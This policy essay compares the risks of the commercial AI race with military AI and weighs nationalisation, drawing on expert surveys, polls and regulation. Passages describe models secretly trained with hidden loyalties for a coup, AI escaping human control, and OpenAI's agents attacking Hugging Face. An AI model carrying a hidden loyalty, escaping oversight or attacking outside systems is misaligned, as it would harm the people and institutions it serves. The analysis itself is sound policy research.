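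Companies also connect the two races by arguing that regulation would help China. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* gives several examples. Meta spent more than $85 million on a campaign group, the American Edge Project, whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The technology investor Marc Andreessen said that when he mentions China to policymakers who favour regulation, they start saying that American companies need to beat the Chinese. The journalist Shakeel Hashim said that experienced lobbyists often talk about China "because it works".

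The argument suits a company in the commercial race because it lets the company present a rule that would cost it money as a threat to the nation. It can also attract public funds. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes a newspaper article in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned about a Chinese lead and called for massive investment in AI infrastructure. Werner notes that Altman used "we" for both himself and the United States.

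Governments have taken up this language, sometimes with the industry's direct help. In 2021 a US government commission warned that the country would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade unless it acted. The commission's chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, founded a company two years later to develop attack drones for Ukraine. In May 2026 President Trump abandoned a draft order that would have made companies submit their models for a government safety review. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had run the administration's AI policy, helped persuade him that a 90-day review would benefit Chinese competitors. People inside the administration replied "What about China?" when AI workers published their open letter about pacing development that summer.

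Like Rendall and colleagues, Werner thinks this talk could create the race it describes. Chinese leaders also hear American companies say that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else, and if they believe it, the logical response is to catch up or to disrupt American progress. China's efforts then seem to prove the companies right. One of Werner's examples is the $47.5 billion fund for computer chips that China announced in May 2024. But that was the third such round of investment in a decade, so China was already trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips before the recent talk of an AI race. American restrictions on chip exports probably influenced China more than anything a company said.

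### The rivalry is real

The United States and China would be rivals even if every AI company stopped lobbying. During the Biden administration, Chinese hackers broke into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. China's military has published thousands of requests for AI-related equipment. American experts think Chinese developers are perhaps six months or less behind in the most advanced models. The National Security Agency is using the AI model Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. It would be a serious mistake for a government to ignore this evidence because lobbyists exaggerate.

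The rivalry is real, but not every argument based on it is good, and the claim about the 90-day review is an example. If American developers could do nothing else during those 90 days while Chinese developers carried on at full speed, a six-month lead would shrink by half, which would be a substantial loss. But a review before release need not stop a company from training its next model, so the loss would probably be smaller. Its size depends on how a government designs the review, which the slogan omits.

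The Trump administration has not consistently put the rivalry first either. In July 2025, after meeting Nvidia's chief executive, Trump let the company resume selling China a type of AI chip that the government had treated as a security threat, provided that the government got a share of the revenue. In June 2026 the administration briefly cut off all foreigners from Mythos, including some of the engineers who had built it. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, complained that the government had first used export controls on AI "to blast an American company".

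Appeals to competition with China don't always prevent oversight. In August 2026 the administration told the leading American developers that it would review their new models after all, to check that people could not use them to make biological weapons or break into classified systems. It exempted open models, including many Chinese ones. According to the *New York Times*, some Chinese officials have privately discussed a form of arms control for AI, which suggests that they don't see AI only as a race to win.

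### What survives of the comparison

The Pentagon's use of commercial models weakens the premise that military AI is narrower than the companies' systems, or that armies adopt AI more slowly. The military can still lag in what it lets people do with a model, as the official who worked faster at home shows. But rules and old computer systems cause this delay, and the Pentagon is trying to remove it.

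It also no longer makes sense to treat the harms from each side as independent and add them up. Suppose a language model tends to invent details when a document is unclear. A public chatbot using the model might tell a patient the wrong dose of a drug, and a military system using it might misreport a ship's cargo as nuclear components. If the company had skipped a test that would have found the flaw, both harms would be partly due to the commercial race.

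The incentives still differ. The company wants revenue and fears losing customers to a rival, while the army fears an enemy and can't go bankrupt, so they would respond differently to the same remedy. A rule that delayed every commercial release until someone had found the flaw could prevent both harms, because the military gets its models from the companies. But that rule would not have corrected the old database that listed the school in Minab as a military site, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not help the patient.

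Accountability differs too, even when the underlying model is identical:

| After a model causes harm | Public chatbot | Military system |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders test it? | Often, by using it | Usually not |
| Who set the rules for its use? | The company, within the law | Mainly the government, within the law |
| Can outsiders read those rules? | Yes, mostly | Only in part, because the government blacks out much of the contracts |
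| Can the victims sue? | Yes, if they can show who caused the harm | Rarely, especially if they are foreigners |

Military secrecy also protects the company. When a chatbot harms a user, people know which company made it. More than two months after CNN reported the false intelligence about the Chinese ship, the public still didn't know which company's model had helped write it.

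## Would the most advanced AI be safer if governments built it?

Putting a government in charge of building frontier AI would probably reduce theft and misuse, and it would end the race between that country's own companies. But it could speed up the race with other countries, and it would give the people who run the government a new way to seize power. Someone could therefore believe the commercial race is the greater danger and still oppose putting the government in charge.

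Considering government development is a useful way to test the case against the companies. If AI is dangerous because companies compete for profit, a developer with no competitors and no need for profit should be much safer, and a national project comes closest to that.

### Proposals for government ownership

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote this to show how firmly Americans have come to believe in a race with China. Critics of the companies would want a government project for a different reason, to escape a race rather than win one.

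Other supporters object to AI's current owners. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it should not belong to oligarchs. In May 2026, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalising parts of the industry. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, replied that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes such proposals as part of a long pattern in which every big change in communications technology has led to calls for central control.

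President Trump has talked about the government owning part of AI companies rather than running them. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June he was open to partial public ownership, as was the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was still considering it in October. OpenAI had reportedly offered the government 5% of its shares, which would be worth $42.6 billion according to an estimate quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026).

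A shareholding like that would not change the race between AI developers, and it might make the government a worse regulator, because the government would lose about $4.3 billion if a safety delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth. The idea that AI would be safer if governments built it involves a more drastic change, in which a government takes over the leading developers or builds frontier models itself.

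### The case for a national project

If the US government merged the leading American developers into one project, the project could finish its tests without worrying that another American company would release a model first. Unlike a company, it wouldn't need customers to pay for its next model. Taxpayers could fund it, so it could keep a dangerous model in a few guarded buildings for years. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years, which would be $150 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy.

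A national project could also protect its models better. The main thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, predicts that a single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to defend them and the government's best security experts. Anthropic has said it would probably need the government's help against the most capable state hackers.

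Merging the companies would also pool their computer chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can spend part of its lead on safety. In a hypothetical case, the best American company needs 12 months to reach the next dangerous level of capability and China needs 18. If the merged project needs eight, the American lead grows from six months to ten, and the project could spend nine months on safety and still finish first.

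### A race between countries

But China might respond by merging its own developers. If that cut its time from 18 months to 12, the American lead in this example would be four months, shorter than before the American merger. Forethought thinks this kind of reaction is likely. It adds that China might try harder to steal the weights, or slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

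The American project might also move more slowly than expected from its pooled chips, because large government projects are bureaucratic and a monopoly may innovate less. People who think AI is advancing too fast might welcome the delay, but it would shrink the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety work. And if a government set up the project to beat China, its leaders would find it politically awkward to pause when the model became dangerous. The Manhattan Project's scientists likewise kept working after Germany's defeat.

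Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, rate several strategies on four dangers. Three of the strategies are relevant here:

| Danger | Companies with light regulation | US national project | International halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High | Low |
| Misuse, for example by terrorists | High | Low | Low |
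| War between great powers | Medium | High | Low |
| Lasting harm to how the world is governed, such as a global dictatorship | Medium | High | Medium |

On these ratings, nationalising the companies would greatly reduce misuse, increase two other dangers and leave the danger of losing control as high as before. This is because the project would still be rushing, now to stay ahead of China, and might build superintelligence before anyone knew how to control it.

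The ratings are coarse judgements. "High" could mean 30% for one strategy and 60% for another, so two strategies with the same rating may not be equal. People who want a halt also have little reason to look for differences between strategies they reject. But Barnett and Scher grant the project one advantage that matters to them. A government that came to think its own project was too dangerous could stop it more easily than it could stop several companies, and might then use the project to enforce a halt.

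The project would also end any competition on safety between American companies, which have a reason to look for faults in each other's models. Forethought therefore argues that the project should be compared with several well-regulated companies. The government could, for instance, require each company to meet strict security standards, and might help them do so. If that is possible, a merger adds much less safety than it seems to. The case for a merger is much stronger if such regulation isn't possible, although a government that can't regulate AI companies well may not run the project well either.

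### Keeping models secure and keeping accidents secret

Guarding a model's weights doesn't require a project to hide its mistakes, but a government would probably do both, since a list of the model's failures is useful to an enemy. Rendall and colleagues expect a race between states to encourage secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder.

Outsiders may learn about incidents much sooner when they involve companies than when they involve the military. Outside researchers published their analysis of the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks, while the Pentagon's report on the strike in Minab was still secret after nearly nine months. OpenAI could have withheld its records, but Hugging Face would still have been free to complain in public. If both had been parts of the same government, outsiders might never have heard about the attack.

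Government ownership would also give Khanna's referee a conflict of interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and Congress split it up in 1974, largely because the two jobs conflicted. A government that had spent $150 billion on an AI project would face a similar conflict each time a safety test went badly.

### A developer that commands an army

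Seizing power by force normally takes the help of many people, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse.

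They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI project could secretly train its models to serve that person, and the models would behave normally until the armed forces depended on them. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than its opponents.

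A single national project would make all of these easier. It would have no competitor with similar models, and no commercial reason to share its best ones. Fewer independent experts would be in a position to notice a hidden loyalty. Suppose any one team of experts has a 30% chance of finding it. With one team, the plotter would probably succeed, but five teams working independently would have an 83% chance of finding it. (These figures are invented, and five projects would also offer five places to hide a loyalty.)

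Companies could misuse the same power. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects that countries will rely on AI to protect them from other people's AI, which could give the leading company unprecedented power. For now, the top developers are only a few months apart, so none can dictate terms to the rest. That could change quickly if AI began to improve itself and one company pulled ahead.

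A chief executive who wanted to rule a country would need to win over or defeat its army, police and courts, but a president already commands the army and appoints many of the people who are supposed to supervise it. Elections and courts restrain presidents in ways that don't apply to chief executives. However, these restraints work partly because officials refuse illegal orders, and AI could replace those officials.

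Forethought considers rules that might make a national project safer, such as a ban on political lobbying or a requirement to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. It doubts that these would be enough, because a project with enormous power could ignore them. Competition doesn't depend on the people in charge choosing to follow a rule, because competitors limit each other's power whether or not they mean to.

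Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be "probably net bad", mainly because of this danger, though it is very unsure. This depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose a national project would cut that chance by a fifth but add five percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of losing control started at 50%, the project would remove ten points of risk and add five, so it would be worth having. At 10%, it would remove only two points and do more harm than good. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended, below 10%. Many other researchers think it is higher, and they could accept Forethought's reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion.

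A government could also take over only part of the work. In one of Forethought's designs, a central project does the most expensive training and the safety tests, then shares slightly less advanced models with companies that adapt and sell them. In another, several companies keep building frontier models but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. Forethought thinks the quality of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

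These designs don't remove the race between countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project that several governments would run together. AI Futures' *AI 2040* describes an almost opposite plan, with public research, dozens of companies at the frontier and no superintelligence until 2040. Both plans depend on cooperation between governments, which merging American companies would not help bring about.

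### Corporate and state disasters

The history of other dangerous technologies offers some evidence about whether companies or states are more careful. Critics of companies often cite Bhopal and the Boeing 737 MAX, but secret state programmes have also had failures.

| Disaster | What happened | Deaths | When the public learned the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, India, 1984 | About 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant | 3,787 by the state government's count; more than 15,000 by some later estimates | The source at once, though the company still blames sabotage |
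| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Faulty sensor readings led software to push two airliners into dives | 346 | Within weeks of the first crash, for the software's role |
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | Anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory | At least 66 | 13 years later |
| US nuclear weapons, 1950–80 | The Pentagon lists 32 serious accidents, including crashes and fires | Dozens, mostly service members; no nuclear explosion | Sometimes within days, but some details took half a century |

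Competition contributed most clearly to the Boeing crashes. Airbus was winning orders with a more fuel-efficient aircraft, so Boeing quickly updated an old design instead of starting again. It also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed simulator training. The pilots' manuals didn't mention the new software, which relied on a single sensor.

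Bhopal is an example of cost-cutting more than of a race between competitors. The plant was losing money, and its managers had roughly halved the crew on the unit that made the gas and switched off the refrigeration meant to keep the gas cool. Indian state institutions also owned part of the company that ran the plant, which makes Bhopal a less clear example of private greed.

The laboratory at Sverdlovsk belonged to a biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union had promised by treaty not to have. Officials couldn't admit the accident without admitting the programme, so they blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

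In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. A government weapons engineer later wrote that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. His assessment became public in 2013.

An accident's death toll can be very different from how dangerous it was. Companies' accidents killed far more people than those in state programmes, but the state programmes were lucky. At Sverdlovsk the wind carried the spores away from most of a city of more than a million people, and at Goldsboro the switch worked.

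The result also depends largely on which cases are chosen. In 1975 the state-built Banqiao dam in China collapsed after a typhoon. The official death toll was about 26,000, and estimates that include disease and famine exceed 150,000. Putting Banqiao in the table instead of Sverdlovsk would make states look much worse than companies. Secrecy biases the choice further, because the table can't include disasters that governments have hidden.

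Exposure also differs. The world has many thousands of chemical plants, while the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen biological weapons sites. If each kind of site had produced one disaster, the risk per site would have been hundreds of times higher for the weapons programme. Nobody has a complete list of accidents for either. Nuclear weapons and airliners are even harder to compare, because most of the weapons sit in storage while an airliner may carry passengers several times a day.

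Fear of a rival state can be enough to make military commanders accept serious risks, even without commercial pressure. For much of the 1960s, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Two of these flights ended in crashes that scattered plutonium, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. The Air Force stopped the flights after the second crash.

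### Does the state keep better control?

Part of the case against the companies is that states keep their AI under better control. A national project probably would control access to a model better, which is an advantage against thieves and terrorists. But outsiders would find it harder to control the project itself. Other countries grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, before the American regulator did, whereas nobody outside the Soviet military could have ordered the laboratory at Sverdlovsk to close.

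Part of the same premise is that military AI is narrower than commercial AI. A national project would end that difference, because the government would own the most capable general-purpose models and probably want to use them for military advantage.

If states are better than companies at controlling AI, that is a reason to nationalise it, since the most dangerous technology would move to the more careful owner. Forethought disagrees with Barnett and Scher about how likely AI is to escape human control and whether frontier development should stop, but both advise against a national project that races to build advanced AI. Their advice counts against the premise that states are better at control, but not against the premise that competition makes companies take too much risk.

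## How do experts and the public rank the two dangers?

In the closest thing to a direct comparison, experts on AI risk gave competition and weapons the same average score for severity, but thought weapons somewhat more likely to cause a catastrophe. American polls show widespread distrust of both AI companies and the government, but no clear view on which is worse. No pollster seems to have asked experts or the public whether the commercial race is more dangerous than state-directed military AI, so the evidence comes from questions that only partly match this one.

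### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts from 37 countries. The study used the Delphi method, with three rounds of the same questions in September, October and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw how the ratings varied and what reasons people had given, and could then change their own ratings. Answers were anonymous, so nobody had to contradict a famous colleague openly. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

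The survey covered 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, and each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. Catastrophic harm included a million or more deaths, $100 billion or more in losses, and a global loss of privacy.

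Experts considered two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The table shows the three most relevant risks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Some figures for privacy and top concerns are only limits. We can infer an upper limit when a risk is missing from the study's lists of the highest-ranked risks. The lower limits come from the finding that all 24 risks had more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with mitigations.

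| | Competitive dynamics | Weapons and cyberattacks | Loss of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who said they knew about it | 68 | 84 | 106 |
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.49 | At most 3.44 |
| Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | More than 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | About 7% | About 12% | Between 5% and 10% |
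| Share of all experts who put it in their top three concerns | At most 21.6% | 26.8% | At most 21.6% |

Two risks can have the same average severity but different chances of catastrophe. Suppose experts gave weapons a 21% chance of level 5, 31% of level 4, 27% of level 3, 18% of level 2 and 3% of level 1. Suppose they gave competition 17%, 34%, 32%, 15% and 2%. Both averages would be 3.49, but weapons would have more of the very worst outcomes and more of the mild ones. (Only the level 5 figures are close to the real results.)

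The average also doesn't reflect how much worse the higher levels are. Going from "substantial" harm, with at most 99 deaths, to "severe" harm, with up to a million, adds one point, and so does going from severe to catastrophic. For anyone who cares mainly about expected deaths, the chance of catastrophe is therefore more useful than the average.

That chance is 4.4 percentage points higher for weapons, but the difference could easily be due to which experts happened to take part. If the two groups of experts were independent, the gap would have a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points. Some experts rated both risks, which may make the true margin a little smaller.

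### Mitigations, privacy and top concerns

Pragmatic mitigations reduce the estimated chance of catastrophe by more than half for competitive dynamics and by just over two-fifths for weapons. The estimate for competitive dynamics started lower and still fell slightly more, so Saeri and colleagues' warning that risks which start high have more room to fall can't explain this difference.

Experts may think competition is easier to control. But the result may also come partly from how the scenario is defined. If every company and government tries to reduce risk, much of the pressure to cut corners is already gone, whereas terrorists and hostile armies need not cooperate. The researchers kept the description of the scenario short, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

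Loss of privacy was not among the five most severe risks, even though the scale sets a low threshold for privacy harms. A breach that exposes the data of more than a million people counts as severe, the same level as a disaster that kills hundreds of thousands. Few people would consider those equally bad, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across different kinds of harm. Privacy would probably have ranked even lower on a stricter scale.

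The privacy category covers mainly leaks of sensitive data and guesses AI makes about people without their consent. Malicious surveillance and disinformation belong to a separate category, which 22.1% of experts put in their top three. One expert worried that the two dangers could combine, with the largest AI companies gathering a critical mass of data and selling it to a government for surveillance.

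More experts chose weapons and cyberattacks as a top-three concern than any other risk. The share was 26.8%, more than twice the 12.5% each risk would get if experts picked three of the 24 at random. All the experts saw all the risks for this question, unlike for the severity ratings. If specialists in weapons are simply more alarmed than specialists in competition, that could distort the severity ratings, but it should matter less here.

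Competitive dynamics tied for first in severity but was not among the experts' five most common concerns. This may be because the question asked which risks they were most concerned about "causing harm", and someone who thinks a race will lead to a dangerous weapon could reasonably choose the weapon rather than the race.

### Why the scores don't settle the question

The score for competitive dynamics covers races between governments as well as companies, because both fall under one category in the MIT repository. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary, also mentions "competition between companies or countries" as a reason some risks may persist.

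The weapons category is also broad, ranging from national programmes for autonomous weapons to a lone attacker using an ordinary AI tool, and it includes cybercrime that kills nobody. One expert thought that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, which would exceed $100 billion over five years. Someone who reasons like this could give the category a high chance of catastrophe without expecting a war.

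These definitions could reverse the ranking. If states accounted for half of the 21.0% chance of catastrophe from weapons, and companies for two-thirds of the 16.6% from competition, state weapons would have a 10.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the commercial race about 11%. The study doesn't show the real shares.

Even the part of the weapons category that concerns states leaves out some military dangers. For example, the false report about a Chinese ship involved no AI weapon, so it fits better under "false or misleading information". Experts gave that category a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, though it also includes everyday chatbot errors. Armed forces are also missing from the seven kinds of actor whose responsibility the experts assessed. The study includes them in the national security sector, which the experts considered one of the most vulnerable to AI risks.

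One risk can also cause the other, as it would if terrorists made a biological weapon with a model that a company had released too early. Adding 16.6% and 21.0% would count such a disaster twice. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 38% if the two kinds never happened together, but only 21% if every catastrophe from competition were also one from weapons. The researchers didn't ask how much the risks overlap.

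### How much weight should the experts' estimates carry?

The study surveyed specialists in AI risk, who have no proven record of accurate forecasts. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the most successful general forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. If these biases raised both scores equally, both dangers would look too large, but their ranking would stay the same.

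Only nine of the experts said they worked for a frontier AI company, and 12 for a government, so few had inside knowledge of either race. A large panel can't make up for information that companies and armies keep secret.

The survey is also about a year old, and 2026 has brought important evidence about both risks. The experts gave their final ratings before Anthropic withdrew its safety pledge and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and before the strike on the school in Minab and the false report about the Chinese ship. Experts might now rate both risks higher, but it is hard to guess which rating would rise more.

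### Whom do Americans distrust more?

Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports the poll that comes closest to a public ranking of the two dangers. In June 2026, 52% of the 1,002 registered voters polled called Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future, and 47% chose big government. In 2019, 35% chose Big Tech and 58% chose big government.

The margin of error for the gap between the two answers is about six points, so Big Tech's five-point lead may be due to chance. The change since 2019 is much too large to be explained that way. But "Big Tech" includes social networks and online shops, and "big government" probably makes many people think of taxes before drones. The poll is evidence that Americans have become more wary of technology companies, but it is weaker evidence that they fear the commercial race more than military AI.

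Three other polls asked separate questions about the two sides: Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), a CBS News poll (2026), and Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026). Morning Consult surveyed people on 25 February, three days before the strike on Minab.

| Poll | Companies | Government or military |
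|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 59% have little or no confidence that companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 67% have little or no confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively |
| Morning Consult, February | 14% trust AI companies most with decisions about AI | 14% trust the military most |
| CBS News, May | 78% think AI companies are trying to give themselves more power | 67% doubt that the government will ensure appropriate use of AI |

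People who told Pew they have no confidence in government regulation of AI may think the government is too weak to restrain AI companies, and may fear the companies most. Pew's figures therefore don't establish that people trust companies slightly more than the government. The same applies to the CBS question.

Other results support this reading. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that Americans would rather have government regulators than technology companies decide how it develops. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by September 2026, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

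Trust in the government also seems to depend on who runs it. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. In 2026, under a Republican president, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. Across both parties, distrust of companies stayed at 59%. Views of the government might shift again after the next change of president, even if what its AI can do stays the same.

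### Public views of military AI

Respondents to Morning Consult's survey were about as worried about military uses of AI as about surveillance. In the survey, 54% were very concerned about weapons that choose and fire on targets without a human, 54% about AI secretly tracking people's online activity, and 53% about the government using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The one-point difference is within the two-point margin of error. The question about online tracking didn't specify whether a company or a government was doing it.

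The respondents trusted AI companies and the military equally little. Even so, 53% preferred letting AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% preferred making the companies give the military full access.

About three weeks after the strike on Minab, 51% of Americans opposed the military's use of AI to select targets and 36% supported it, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among the youngest adults, 69% opposed it and 24% supported it. The public was almost evenly divided on military surveillance for security purposes. These answers show what people would allow, which can differ from what they think is most dangerous. Someone could oppose AI targeting on principle and still expect AI companies to do more harm.

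In a September Quinnipiac University poll, more people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous agents doing so (33%). This doesn't show whether people consider military AI the greater risk, because the humans could be criminals or executives as well as soldiers, and a dangerous agent could come from a company or an army.

The public seems less concerned about losing a race with China than many politicians are. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

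All of these polls are American. People in Iran, who have lived under AI-assisted bombing, might rank the dangers differently.

Americans were worried about privacy before most of them had used a chatbot. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites a 2023 Pew poll in which 81% were concerned about how companies used their data and 71% about how the government did. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that by February 2026, about seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expected more security.

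The public's views deserve more weight on privacy than on the risk of war. Part of the harm from losing privacy is how much people mind it, and they know that better than any expert. They don't have that advantage when judging how likely a false intelligence report is to start a war.

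## Which is easier to restrain, an AI company or a military?

An AI company is easier to restrain than a military, at least when a government wants to. A company has to obey courts and regulators wherever it does business. A military answers mainly to its own government, which can change the military's rules or decline to enforce them. In 2026, though, the US government mostly chose not to use its power over AI companies.

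### Lawsuits

Lawsuits have changed some chatbots without new legislation. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. The following May, a federal judge allowed her to argue that the app was a defective product. By the end of 2025, before any court had found it liable, the company had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Politicians were also pressing the company, so the lawsuit may not have been the only cause of the change.

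David Sacks, who still advises President Trump on AI, thinks liability should be the main restraint on AI companies. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). From 9 December 2026, the European Union will extend strict product liability to standalone software, so a victim will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

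Liability works best when the harm is easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for. Amodei therefore wants safety laws as well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that obeying such laws should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that liability is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

Data protection law has also changed what companies offer in Europe, although regulators there have struggled to make a fine stick.

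### Laws on frontier models

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Felstead notes that such rules raise safety standards across the industry in a coordinated way, which addresses each company's fear of being the only careful one.

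The EU amended the Act in 2026, loosening one part and tightening another. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But each company writes its own framework and may weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could still withdraw a pledge, as Anthropic did in February, without breaking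 the law.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that in less than 11 minutes, whereas the maximum European fine would take it about 11 days.

Federal law may override SB 53. The White House has proposed a national policy framework that would override state AI laws, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan negotiated the Great American AI Act, which would set federal safety rules and also override state laws. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Trahan decided to support it after Anthropic announced Mythos. On 23 July, they and four colleagues from both parties introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the seven weeks between the draft and the bill fast for Congress.

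Passing the bill is taking longer. In early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement. Fortune (2026) called the review of new models that President Trump ordered in June a "voluntary collaboration".

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and independent board members make sure problems get fixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,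 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

| Restraint on companies | Does it bind anyone? | Can outsiders check? | Does it cover military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Yes, after a judgment or settlement | Often, because courts can demand records | Rarely |
| European data protection law | Yes | Partly, because regulators can investigate | Mostly not |
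| EU AI Act | Yes | Partly, because regulators can demand documents and examine models | Not if the AI is exclusively military |
| SB 53 | Yes, large developers | Only through company reports and whistleblowers | No |
| White House Accord | No | Partly, through auditors | No |
| Amodei's proposals | Only if Congress passes them | Yes, through evaluators inside the companies | Only indirectly, through models that armies also use |

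### Can companies slow down together?

According to Felstead, companies could cooperate on safety by testing one another's models, sharing accident reports, pooling computing power for safety research, or agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. A joint pause would slow the race most, but it is also the riskiest of these under competition law because it resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict output. Sharing accident reports is less risky because it doesn't reduce what anyone sells.

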